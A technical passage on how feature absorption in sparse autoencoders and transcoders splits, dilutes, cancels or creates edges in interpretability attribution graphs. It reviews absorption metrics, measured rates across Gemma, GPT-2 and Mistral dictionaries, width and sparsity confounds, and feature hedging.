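TWERA keeps all four edges because it divides by how often the target is active, which avoids penalizing a rare parent feature. But its sensitivity to the choice of text is a weakness, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) also points out. In a collection of documents where each of the three words makes up 2% of tokens and the parent feature is still present on 10%, the edge from the parent's latent falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and the edge from each word's latent rises from 0.10 to 0.20, even though no weight in the model or the dictionary has changed. In a clean dictionary, the single edge would stay at 1 in both collections.

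You can't detect the split by counting edges on one prompt, because every word with the parent feature has exactly one edge to the target, both before and after absorption. Only the edge's starting point differs, so the graphs for "short" and "snake" seem to describe different mechanisms. If a researcher merges graphs from many prompts and keeps every edge that appears at least once, the count rises to four. It falls to zero if they keep only edges that appear on every prompt where the target is active, and it is one if they keep edges that appear on at least half of those prompts.

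Real dictionaries can spread an interaction much more thinly. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, *A Geometric View* found about 79 absorbing latents per letter, 26 of which accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. Absorption rates for SAEs of this width at L0 values of 20 to 40 were 22–32%, close to the 30% in the example. If 79 latents share that 30%, one edge becomes 80, and the new edges have a mean attribution of about 0.0004. The 26 largest would average about 0.0006. A researcher would have to lower the threshold more than thirtyfold to recover even half of the missing effect, which would also admit far more interference. This calculation treats all tokens of a letter as equally common, but the measurements come from a list of vocabulary tokens and don't reflect how often each appears in text.

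The parent's edge can also disappear. With a threshold of 0.02, this happens once other latents have absorbed more than 80% of the parent's occurrences. If no absorbing latent covers more than 2% of tokens either, no edge remains, even though the model's interaction is as strong as before.

### Joint effects multiply

Absorption splits a joint effect more finely than a single edge, because it can happen on both sides. Suppose that a later latent fires only when two general features are present together. If m latents absorb the first feature and n latents absorb the second, any of 1 + m latents can represent the first and any of 1 + n can represent the second. Up to

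$$(1+m)(1+n)$$

pairs of latents then carry one interaction between two features. With three absorbing latents on each side, this is 16 pairs. For an interaction among three features with three absorbing latents each, it is up to 64 triples. At 79 absorbing latents per feature, the limits are 6,400 pairs and 512,000 triples.

If two features like the one in the worked count are independent and each present on 10% of tokens, they occur together on 1% of tokens. The table divides these tokens according to which latents fire.

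| Which latents fire | Number of pairs | Share of tokens for each pair | Share of the whole interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both general latents | 1 | 0.49% | 49% |
| One general latent and one word's latent | 6 | 0.07% | 42% |
| Two words' latents | 9 | 0.01% | 9% |

The pair of general latents carries only 49% (0.7²) of the interaction, even though each general latent fires on 70% of its feature's occurrences. With three features, the triple of general latents carries 34% (0.7³). A threshold that loses 30% of a single edge can therefore lose 51% of a pair's joint effect and 66% of a triple's. The smallest pairs are also hard to measure, because each of the nine pairs of word latents occurs on one token in 10,000. A researcher would need about a million tokens to see a hundred examples of each.

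The limit of (1 + m)(1 + n) is often too high, because some combinations of words never occur and one specific latent can absorb both general features. Suppose the latent for a word absorbs both "starts with S" and "is an adjective". Each feature contributes 2 to a target that fires only at 3 or more, so the target needs both. After absorption, the word's latent contributes 4 by itself. For that word, the joint effect is now an ordinary single edge, and no experiment on pairs of latents will find it.

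Which latents a study tests also affects which interactions it finds. Ma and colleagues looked for interactions among the 16 most active latents on each prompt. An inactive parent latent can't be among them, so on absorbed words this procedure tests the word's latent instead.

### Parent and child latents stop firing together

Some methods connect latents that are often active at the same time. In the worked example, a clean dictionary would have the parent's latent active on 10% of tokens and a word's latent on 1%, always together with the parent's. The two would therefore co-activate on 1% of tokens, ten times the 0.1% expected if they were independent. After full absorption they never co-activate, so a table of co-activations loses pairs like this one, in which one concept implies the other.

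The graphs in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) include edges between latents that recur together. In such a graph, "short" and "starts with S" would look unrelated if the researcher counted co-activation token by token. Counting by sentence would restore part of the link, because another word in the sentence may activate "starts with S". But it would link "starts with S" just as readily to latents for words that don't start with S.

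Under partial absorption, the result depends on the measure. In the toy experiment with δ near 0.78, the two latents have activations of 0.22 and 1.27 when both features are at strength 1. A count of tokens on which both latents fire would still include this case. But the product of the activations falls from 1 to 0.28, so a measure that uses the product would make the link look almost three quarters weaker.

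Measurements on trained dictionaries agree with the direction of the effect. *A Geometric View* found that in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, at an L0 of 40, the parent's latent fired on 41% of the occasions when a child's latent did. At an L0 of 160, it fired on 91%. A perfect dictionary wouldn't reach 100% on this measure, because a latent counted as a child if as few as half of its tokens started with the letter. At an L0 of 640 the figure was 99%, but the parent's latent also fired on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. High co-activation alone therefore doesn't show that a dictionary represents the hierarchy well.

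The negative weight that encodes an exception connects an earlier "short" latent to a later "starts with S" latent that is silent whenever the first is active. ERA and TWERA, which depend on co-activation, are both zero for this pair, so filtering on them removes an edge that only the dictionary created. But as Ameisen and colleagues note, such filters also miss real inhibition, in which the model consistently uses one feature to prevent another. The two cases look alike in co-activation data, so a researcher can't use that data to keep one and discard the other.

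### What can happen to an edge

The table collects the possible changes for a parent feature and its absorbing latents. Several can affect the same parent at once.

| Change | When it happens | Strength without absorption | Strength with absorption | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocated | A target reads the parent feature, and a child is present | α from the parent's latent | α from the child's latent at δ = 1 | Same on one prompt, higher over many prompts |
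| Diluted | Absorption is partial, or many latents absorb the parent | α from one latent | (1 − δ)α and δα on a child input, or a small mean attribution from each of many latents | Higher without a threshold, the same or lower with one |
| Cancelled | A target reads $f_1 - f_2$, or a source writes $f_1 + f_2$ | −α from the child's latent, or γ onto the parent's latent | 0 at δ = 1 | Lower |
| Newly created | A source writes only the child feature, or two dictionaries absorb by different amounts | 0 | −δη, or δ − ε | Higher for virtual weights |

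The first assumption behind these results is that features are perpendicular. If the cosine similarity between parent and child is c, even a clean child latent has a weight of αc onto a target that reads only the parent. At c = 0.1, that is a tenth of the parent's weight, so a small edge from a specific latent isn't evidence of absorption on its own. The attributions still add up to the same total without perpendicular features, as long as the reconstruction is unchanged.

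The proof also assumes that the child never occurs without the parent. The absorbing latents in *A Geometric View* were not strict children, since about half of the tokens they fired on did not start with the relevant letter. One of them fires on "st" anywhere in a token, and only 56% of its tokens start with S. It absorbs "starts with S" on words like "stasis", but it also fires on "RestController". Because a latent always writes the same direction, it passes some of "starts with S" to later latents on "RestController" too, unless other latents compensate. A relocated edge can therefore be active on inputs where the original interaction is absent.

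The dictionary's biases and thresholds can make the rule about totals fail. Suppose δ is 0.78 and the parent's latent stays at zero unless its input is at least 0.3. On a child input, the parent's latent would have an activation of 0.22, but this is below the threshold, so it stays at zero. The child's latent supplies 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the remaining 0.22 is missing from the reconstruction. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have separate nodes for reconstruction errors, so 22% of the interaction would start at an error node that has no interpretation.

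The formulas cover only direct paths between two latents, though they extend to paths through attention if the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed. They don't cover effects on the attention patterns, or paths through a third latent, whose threshold can turn a small change in input into a large change in activation.

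## Testing whether a general latent has been absorbed

The formulas so far take δ, the amount of absorption, as given. In a trained dictionary we don't know δ, and we can't infer it from the reconstruction or the input to a later latent, because neither changes with δ. A test needs evidence from outside the dictionary that the parent feature is present when the parent's latent is inactive. Chanin and colleagues used spelling, because a word's first letter is easy to label and Gemma-2-2B identifies it reliably.

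### The test step by step

1. **Label a concept.** The inputs are single tokens made up of English letters, each labelled with its first letter. Each token appears in a prompt that asks for its first letter, after a few solved examples.
2. **Train a probe.** For each letter, a linear classifier learns to recognise the letter from the model's activation at the word's token. Its weights give the probe direction. The classifier trains on 80% of the tokens, and all later steps use the other 20%.
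3. **Pick the main latents by k-sparse probing.** A classifier trained on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, ranks them by weight. A new classifier then uses only the top k. Starting from one latent, the researcher adds the next one only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision (the share of the classifier's positives that are correct) and recall (the share of the letter's tokens that it finds).
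4. **Collect the misses.** These are tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires.
5. **Find what carries the direction.** On each missed token, the researcher looks for another latent that supplies the probe direction in place of the main ones.

The F1 rule in step 3 separates feature splitting from absorption. For example, the latent for the letter L had split into one for uppercase and one for lowercase. Adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent raised it by less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 separates such cases well.

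Even so, whether the rule counts a latent as absorbing depends partly on how many words it takes over. Suppose the main latent makes no false alarms and fires on 90% of a letter's words, which gives an F1 of 0.947. Adding a latent that covers another 4% of the words raises F1 to 0.969, so that latent stays outside the main set and can count as absorbing. One that covers another 6% raises F1 to 0.980, so it joins the main set as a split and its words no longer count as misses. An edge from the parent feature breaks into two in both cases, but only the smaller latent can add to the absorption rate.

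### The word "short"

The "short" example comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. The dictionary is from layer 3 and has a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 is the main latent for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. Latent 1085 is the absorbing latent and also responds to variants such as "SHORT". A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate latent 6510 most strongly could find false alarms but not misses such as "short".

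When Chanin and colleagues set the latents to zero one at a time, they added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that nothing else about the activation changed. They measured the model's preference for the correct letter y as its score (logit) minus the average score of the 25 others:

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

Only latent 1085 had a large effect on m. This could be because it supplies the first letter, or because it supplies the word's identity, which the model needs to work out the letter. The effect almost vanished after the probe direction was removed from the latent's contribution, which rules out the second explanation for this prompt.

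Latent 1085 is strongly active but only weakly aligned with the probe direction (cosine similarity 0.12), so a threshold on virtual weights can drop its edge even when a threshold on attributions keeps it. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected are similarly weakly aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.05 to 0.15.

Some absorbing latents are much better aligned. The "st" latent from *A Geometric View*, number 2108 in a TopK dictionary with about 4,000 latents, has a cosine similarity of 0.476 with the direction for S, so a graph of weights would probably keep its edge. Its attribution is still misleading, because on eight example words the latent contributed between 1.14 and 2.05 times as much of the S direction as the model's activation contained. Other latents, the bias or the reconstruction error must cancel the excess, so a graph for such a word can show an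 overly strong edge along with negative edges that correct it.

Absorption may also explain an uneven result from an editing experiment. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model give the wrong first letter for a word by turning off the main latent for the true letter and turning on the one for another letter. With the best dictionaries this worked well on average, but the edit completely changed the model's answer for some words and had no effect on others. It should have no effect when another latent supplies the word's first letter, but they did not check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

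### Two ways to score a missed token

Chanin and colleagues score absorption by its effect on the model's answer. For each missed token they estimate the effect of removing each latent, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to removing them one by one. They count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is then

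$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

If a letter has more than 200 misses, they estimate the number of absorbed tokens from a random sample of 200. They say any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about as well as the values they used.

This causal metric stops working in the later layers. Around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention copies the first letter from the word to the position where the model answers. After that, removing a latent at the word has almost no effect on the answer, so the researchers applied the metric only to layers 0 to 17. They expect absorption to occur in later layers too.

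Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, replaced the removal of latents with a projection, which works at every layer. Each latent contributes some amount of the probe direction p, equal to its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with p:

$$c_i = f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

If the main latents contribute less of the direction than the activation itself contains, the score for that token is

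$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}$$

The sum over absorbing latents includes only positive contributions. The dictionary's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues chose this form because they had seen many cases in which the main latent fired weakly or several latents absorbed the feature together, and in some dictionaries these cases made up most of the absorption.

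*A Geometric View* uses an intermediate rule, which requires all main latents to be inactive. One other latent must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe direction and supply at least 40% of the amount of that direction in the activation. The table applies the three definitions to invented tokens whose activations each contain 10 units of the probe direction. Its results for the causal metric are based on the assumption that a latent's effect on the answer is proportional to its contribution.

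| Main latents supply | Other latents supply | Causal metric | 40% rule | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 from one latent | Absorbed | Absorbed | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 7.8 from one latent | Not absorbed | Not absorbed | 0.78 |
| 0 | 4.5 from each of two latents | Not absorbed | Absorbed | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.1 from each of 30 latents | Not absorbed | Not absorbed | 1.00 |
| 9 | +0.04 from each of 50 latents, −0.04 from each of 50 | Not absorbed | Not absorbed | 0.18 |

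The middle rows show why Chanin and colleagues think their absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires, and tokens on which two or more latents absorb the feature together. Both omissions matter for an edge count because either kind of absorption weakens the parent's edge.

The last two rows show the opposite problem. *SAEBench* lists a minimum share of 0 and a minimum cosine similarity of −1, so neither condition excludes anything. An inactive main latent then gives a score of 1 if any other latent contributes even a little of the direction. Even when the main latent contributes most of the direction, the score is above zero, because small positive contributions add up while negative ones are ignored. *A Geometric View* uses stricter thresholds but also attributes them to *SAEBench*, so anyone comparing scores should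 check which thresholds produced them.

The choice of definition can reverse how dictionary types rank. At a width of about 65,000, Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU dictionaries did worse on absorption than every other type. *A Geometric View* tested ReLU and TopK dictionaries from the same collection and found absorption rates of at most 7.8% for the ReLU dictionaries, far below those of the sparsest wide TopK dictionaries. The likely reason is the case in the fourth row of the table. When a dictionary has no good latent for a letter, many latents each supply a little of the letter's direction. The projection score counts this as complete absorption, while the 40% rule counts it as none.

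### How often absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and a smaller number that they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and found absorption in all of them. The rate was higher in sparser and wider dictionaries, showed no clear pattern across layers and varied greatly from letter to letter. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, report two rates for each dictionary. Full absorption requires every main latent to fall below an activation threshold while another latent supplies a substantial part of the direction. Mean absorption is a fractional score that includes partial cases.

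| Model and dictionary | L0 | Measure | First-letter absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, TopK, width 65,000 | 20–40 | 40% rule | 22–32% |
| Gemma-2-2B, TopK, all three widths tested | 160 or more | 40% rule | at most 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU, all three widths tested | 18–694 | 40% rule | at most 7.8% |
| GPT-2 small, BatchTopK, width 24,576 | 120 | Full | 21.4% |
| GPT-2 small, BatchTopK, width 24,576 | 120 | Mean | 25.3% |
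| Mistral-7B, ReLU | not stated | Full | 17.0% |
| Mistral-7B, ReLU | not stated | Mean | 66.1% |

The Gemma figures come from *A Geometric View*, the others from Dalili and Mahdavi. Including partial cases adds only four percentage points to the rate in the GPT-2 dictionary but nearly quadruples it in the Mistral dictionary. In Mistral, other latents supply on average about two thirds of what the dictionary represents of the first letter, but a researcher who knew only the full rate would conclude that five in six words leave the parent's edge intact. Some of that two thirds may be the scattered small contributions shown in the fourth and fifth rows of the earlier table, which the mean rate doesn't separate from true partial absorption.

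An average over letters can also understate absorption for a particular letter. In the TopK dictionary that contains the "st" latent, the absorption rate over all tokens is 4%. For S alone, the main latent misses 682 test tokens, or 23% of the S tokens. Other latents absorb 486 of these, about 16% of the S tokens, and the "st" latent accounts for 306 of those 486. Someone studying a circuit for S-words would therefore encounter roughly four times as much absorption as the overall rate suggests.

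The rate also depends on whether the average weights every token or every letter equally. For the TopK dictionary of width 65,000 at an L0 of 40, *A Geometric View* gives a rate of 41% when weighting by token, above the 22–32% range for averages that weight letters equally. Letters with many words must therefore have higher rates than letters with few.

#### Concepts other than spelling

First letters are an unusual test case, because a word's spelling has little to do with its meaning. Dalili and Mahdavi repeated the measurement on GPT-2 for ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. For weekdays, the parent feature is something like "is a weekday" and the children are the individual days. They used natural occurrences in web text instead of a word list. Mean absorption was between 46% and 55% for three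 types of dictionary, about twice the 25% measured on first letters for one of those types.

These results show that the problem extends well beyond spelling, but the size of the difference is harder to interpret. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some of the families are not single directions in the model. In Mistral-7B, for example, the days and months lie on rings. Covering a ring may take several latents even without absorption, and a score that compares the main latents with all others doesn't distinguish this from a child's latent taking over its parent's direction.

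Absorption also affects vision models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionaries trained on visual data for absorption in parent-child pairs such as "tennis" and "tennis racket". It distinguishes a hard form, in which the parent's latent switches off, from a soft form, in which the parent's latent weakens as the child's becomes more active. Both forms systematically damaged the extracted hierarchies.

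Little is known about how far apart two rates must be for the difference to be meaningful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated six SAEBench evaluations on one fixed dictionary with different random seeds, but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure and does not measure general quality. The standard deviation ranged from 0.2% to more than 20% of the average score, depending on the evaluation. For TopK dictionaries on the ten families, Dalili and Mahdavi report an average rate of 52.7% over three training runs with a standard deviation of 18 points, so a single run could easily rank such a dictionary above or below another type by chance.

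### Silence without absorption

Step 5 is necessary because not every miss is absorption, as *A Geometric View* shows. In its ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9–70% of a letter's tokens, yet no other latent absorbed the rest. These dictionaries have no latent that represents the letter. Across all 36 dictionaries, the share of tokens that the main latents missed had almost no correlation with the absorption rate (r = 0.15). The correlation was 0.95 when a miss counted only if another latent that strongly favours the letter fired on the same token.

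If another latent has absorbed the feature, the parent's edge starts at that latent, and a researcher can find the edge and add it back to the edge count. If no latent has absorbed the feature, the probe direction is either spread thinly over many latents or missing from the reconstruction. The interaction then appears in an attribution graph as many edges below the threshold or as an edge from an error node, and searching for an absorbing latent will not recover it.

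A general latent sometimes fails to fire because the feature is weak in the model itself. Many of the words that the letter latents missed were not English. For example, the latents missed 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the probe classified correctly, and only one of those misses was a case of absorption. For verbs beginning with "me-" and a nasal sound, 6 of 243 misses were absorption. The model represents the first letter of these words only weakly, and when the parent feature is barely present, a weak or missing edge may be correct.

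The label may also fail to match the concept the model uses. For each letter in each dictionary, *A Geometric View* looked for the most specific latent that fires on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of the 936 dictionary-letter pairs had one that matched the letter closely. Most of the latents it found responded to something broader, roughly "this letter is near the start". For example, the latent for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". A probe trained on first letters finds the direction that best separates the researcher's categories, and a main latent can differ from the probe because it tracks a slightly different feature that the model does use.

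A near-zero absorption rate doesn't prove that a dictionary is good either. In the TopK dictionary of width 65,000 at an L0 of 640, the absorption rate was zero, but only 16% of the tokens that activated a letter's main latent started with that letter. A latent that fires on almost everything misses few of the tokens it should fire on, so there are few cases for another latent to absorb. Precision and recall should therefore accompany any absorption rate.

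### Detecting absorption without labels

The test works only for concepts that someone has labeled. This seriously limits its use for an edge count, because a graph can contain thousands of latents and few of them correspond to a list of words.

Absorption is easy to measure without the probe. *A Geometric View* chose each letter's main latents by comparing their average activation on tokens that start with the letter and tokens that don't. It then counted the tokens on which no main latent fired but another latent did, provided that at least half of the tokens this other latent fires on start with the letter. Across the TopK dictionaries, this count had a correlation of 0.993 with the rate from the probe. But the method still requires knowing which words start with the letter.

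Testing for absorption without labels is much harder. One method is to look for two latents that have similar effects on later layers but never fire on the same token. "Short" and "starts with S" fit this description after full absorption, because both supply the first letter and they are never active together. Researchers tried this on Gemma-2-2B with two Gemma Scope dictionaries. They set latents in the earlier dictionary to zero, recorded the change in every latent of the later one, and compared these changes for pairs of earlier latents that had not fired together.

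Similarity of effects was a poor guide to absorption. The pairs did not divide into one group with similar effects and one without, as they should have if the test worked, and pairs that looked like absorption came from both ends of the range. In some proposed pairs, the two latents were unrelated. In others, the latents fired together once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt, although the co-activation data already covered about a million prompts. Other pairs consisted of latents for single tokens, such as "Barack" and "Obama", which can never fire on the same token and naturally have similar effects.

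More data might remove the coincidences, but it would not fix two problems with the method. First, feature splitting produces the same pattern. For example, latents for uppercase and lowercase L also have similar effects and share no tokens. Second, the method fails if the later dictionary has absorbed the same feature, because each earlier latent then affects only its own counterpart and the two lists of changes have nothing in common. Using a later dictionary with a different random seed may help, but only if it absorbs different words.

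Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder, since an absorbing latent's decoder includes a direction that its encoder lacks. The mismatch is large in the proof, where the cosine similarity between the two is 0.71 at full absorption, but it may be too small to see in practice. If the "short" latent's encoder matched its decoder in everything except the S direction, their cosine similarity would still be 0.993. The encoder and decoder can also differ for many other reasons, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge.

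Grandien and colleagues propose scores that require a list of parent and child latents but no labels. One score is the probability that the parent's latent fires when the child's does, which decreases under hard absorption. Another is how often the parent's latent is at least as active as the child's when both fire. In the toy example of partial absorption, the parent's latent has an activation of 0.22 and the child's has 1.27, so the pair passes the first check but fails the second. Grandien and colleagues also correlate the parent's activation with that of its most active child to detect soft absorption.

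All of these scores depend on how the researcher found the pairs. A common method is to link latents that often fire together. The latents in a fully absorbed pair never fire together, so this method would miss them, and the scores would cover only pairs that were not fully absorbed.

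## Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Absorption requires a latent for the child as well as one for the parent. A latent for "short" can represent the word's first letter in place of "starts with S", but only if the dictionary contains that latent. A wider dictionary has room for latents for single words such as "short", "snake" and "stone", any of which can absorb "starts with S". Two dictionaries for the same activations can therefore have different edges just because one is wider.

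In theory, this process can continue until the dictionary has one latent for every data point. Dorrell explains that such a dictionary can be optimal when width is unlimited, because a single latent pointing straight at an input gives the same reconstruction as two active latents with different decoder directions, at a lower L1 penalty. The dictionary would then have no general latents, and every edge would start from a latent for one input. But extra width doesn't always have this effect. For artificial cross-shaped data, an optimal dictionary uses only four of its 30 latents, one for each arm.

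### Measurements at different widths

Chanin and colleagues compared Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B. They found higher mean absorption rates in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, as measured by L0. Switching first-letter latents on and off to change the model's answer also worked better with the narrower dictionaries. This could be because the main latents carry more of the first-letter information in narrower dictionaries, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

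Karvonen and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training seven types of dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, with the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They averaged the results for dictionaries with an L0 between 40 and 200. Absorption worsened with width for every type, but only slightly for Matryoshka dictionaries, in which smaller groups of latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

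Karvonen and colleagues also tested wider dictionaries from Gemma Scope, with 16,000 to 1 million latents, at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Absorption again got worse with width in both models.

Two results limit the trend. On the much smaller Pythia-160m, absorption followed substantially different patterns, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker representation of concepts such as spelling. By the stricter measure in *A Geometric View*, TopK dictionaries with a high L0 (160 or more) absorbed very little at any width tested.

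The test may also exaggerate the effect of width, because its F1 rule counts a latent as a split if it covers many of a letter's words and as a possible absorbing latent if it covers few. Suppose the main latent for a letter fires on 88% of the letter's words and on no other words. If one latent in a narrow dictionary covers the other 12%, it counts as a split and the absorption rate is zero. If three latents in a wider dictionary cover 4% each, none of them counts as a split and the absorption rate can reach 12%. Part of the measured increase may therefore be ordinary splitting into latents that each cover too few words to count as splits. The distinction between splitting and absorption matters less for an edge count, because the parent's edge breaks into two in the narrow dictionary and four in the wider one.

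Another evaluation by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that wider dictionaries spread a concept over more latents. It sets the latents most responsible for an unwanted concept, such as gender, to zero and measures how much less a profession classifier relies on that concept. For most dictionary types, removing a fixed number of latents worked less well in wider dictionaries. Splitting and absorption could both cause this.

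### Separating width from sparsity

Lower L0 also increases absorption. If the wider of two dictionaries is also sparser, its higher absorption rate could come from its width or its sparsity, so the two must be compared at matched L0. The table shows how closely each comparison matched L0.

| Comparison | Widths | Matched L0 | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues, Gemma Scope | 16,000 and 65,000 | Not in pairs, but plotted against L0 | 4 and 8 billion |
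| Karvonen and colleagues, TopK types | 4,000 to 65,000 | Yes, at six values from 20 to 640 | 500 million at every width |
| Karvonen and colleagues, other types | 4,000 to 65,000 | Approximately, with the same six targets | 500 million at every width |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma Scope | 16,000 to 1 million | Not in pairs, but plotted against L0 | 4 to 16 billion |

The TopK types give the best evidence because researchers set their L0 directly. The other types use a sparsity penalty whose effect on L0 is hard to predict, so their average over L0 values from 40 to 200 may cover somewhat different values at each width.

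Training length is another confound. According to *The Geometric Wall* (2026), the number of tokens a dictionary needs grows roughly as its width to the power 0.65, a rule that comes from TopK dictionaries for GPT-4. If 4 billion tokens are enough for 16,000 latents, a million latents would need about 60 billion. The widest Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 16 billion, about a quarter of that. By the same rule, Karvonen and colleagues' 65,000-latent dictionaries needed about six times as many tokens as their 4,000-latent ones, but were trained on the same number. Most scores for their 16,000-latent dictionaries changed little after the first 50 million tokens, which makes short training a less likely explanation. They did not report the same check for the 65,000-latent dictionaries.

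A researcher could also match dictionaries on reconstruction quality. A wider dictionary usually reconstructs the activation better at the same L0, so matching reconstruction would require giving the wider one a lower L0, which would increase its absorption. Matching L0 also keeps the number of candidate edges per token the same in attribution graphs, though not for virtual weights.

### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

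Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic observed a related effect of width in transcoders. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" latent should be. Each latent they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the latents appeared to become less general as the transcoder grew. The transcoders for this model had between 300,000 and 30 million latents in total.

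Ameisen and colleagues present this as an example of feature splitting. Several latents, each for a different kind of context that leads to "during", would produce this result without absorption. To show absorption, they would have needed a general latent that fails to activate on some of the prompts, and evidence that another latent supplies its direction on those prompts. They had no probe for the parent feature, and the model may not have a single "say 'during'" feature.

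The test is also so strict that a general latent with a few gaps could fail it. A latent that fires on 90% of the contexts that lead to "during" has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of firing on all of twelve randomly chosen ones. L0 also fell as the transcoders for Haiku grew, so the decline in generality may come partly from greater sparsity.

Whatever its cause, the loss of generality affects anyone who combines graphs from several prompts, because fewer edges will appear on all of the prompts and more will appear on only some of them.

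### What width does to an edge count

In the earlier example, a parent feature was present on 10% of tokens and drove one later latent with weight 1. Suppose those tokens are ten equally common words, each making up 1% of the text. A narrow dictionary absorbs the feature on three of the words, as before, and a wide one absorbs it on seven. The general latent's edge then has a mean attribution of 0.07 in the narrow dictionary and 0.03 in the wide one. Each absorbing latent's edge has a mean attribution of 0.01 in both.

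| Threshold on mean attribution | No absorption | Three words absorbed | Seven words absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 edge, 100% of the effect | 4 edges, 100% | 8 edges, 100% |
| 0.02 | 1 edge, 100% | 1 edge, 70% | 1 edge, 30% |
| 0.05 | 1 edge, 100% | 1 edge, 70% | no edges |

Depending on the threshold, the number of edges doubles, stays at one or drops to zero from the narrow dictionary to the wide one, although the model has one interaction throughout. A researcher who raises the threshold for the wider dictionary to exclude chance connections could lower the count. For example, four edges at 0.005 become one at 0.02, which makes the computation seem simpler.

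Joint effects change even more. If a later latent requires both of two such features, and the two occur independently, the maximum number of pairs of latents that carry the interaction rises from 16 to 64, and the share carried by the pair of general latents falls from 49% (0.7²) to 9% (0.3²).

On a single prompt, this interaction is still one edge at either width. If the word's latent has fully absorbed the first letter, a target that depends on both the first letter and the word itself has one fewer edge. A wider dictionary can therefore have fewer edges on each prompt but more edges over the whole text.

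Connecting dictionaries of different widths also creates the spurious edges that arise when two dictionaries absorb by different amounts. Suppose seven words are absorbed in the earlier, wide dictionary and only three of them in the later, narrow one. The other four words then each have an edge of +1 to "starts with S".

These results are calculated, and the size of the effect in real graphs is unknown because no study appears to have measured both absorption and edge counts on the same dictionaries across different widths. Karvonen and colleagues varied width and measured absorption but did not count edges. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from transcoders of different sizes and measured how much of the computation the latents captured, but did not measure absorption.

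### Why a narrower dictionary is no cure

Narrow dictionaries have their own problems for counting edges, even if wide ones absorb more. Ameisen and colleagues note that smaller transcoders might give more general latents but would capture less of the model's computation. Narrow dictionaries also have a more specific problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named feature hedging in *Feature Hedging*. When a dictionary has too few latents to give two correlated features one each, training mixes part of the missing feature into the latent for the other. The reconstruction error causes this mixing, not the sparsity penalty.

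The simplest case is a dictionary with a single latent and two perpendicular features, a parent $f_1$ and a child $f_2$. Suppose that the latent reads and writes the same direction $a f_1 + b f_2$, which has length 1. If the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the child with probability $p_{11}$, the average squared error is

$$p_{10}(1 - a^2) + p_{11}\left(2 - (a+b)^2\right)$$

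With the frequencies from the earlier toy model of absorption, $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, a clean parent latent (a = 1, b = 0) has an error of 0.05 because it misses the child completely. The lowest possible error is 0.038, at a = 0.97 and b = 0.23. This mixture adds a small error whenever the parent occurs alone, but reduces the error on child inputs from 1 to 0.55.

Training gave nearly the same result. With these frequencies, the single latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help, because mixing in the child doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs. With a second latent, the same features produce absorption instead.

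Hedging can also occur between features that don't form a hierarchy. When two features were less likely to occur together than apart, the latent for one included a negative amount of the other. When they were positively correlated but each could occur alone, a strong enough penalty kept the latent from mixing them. In both cases, a dictionary with two latents recovered both features.

The weights in the calculation determine the effect on edges. The table gives the input that each of three targets should receive and the attribution from the hedged latent.

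| What the target reads | Parent alone: correct input | Parent alone: hedged latent | Parent and child: correct input | Parent and child: hedged latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only, $f_1$ | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Child only, $f_2$ | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.28 |
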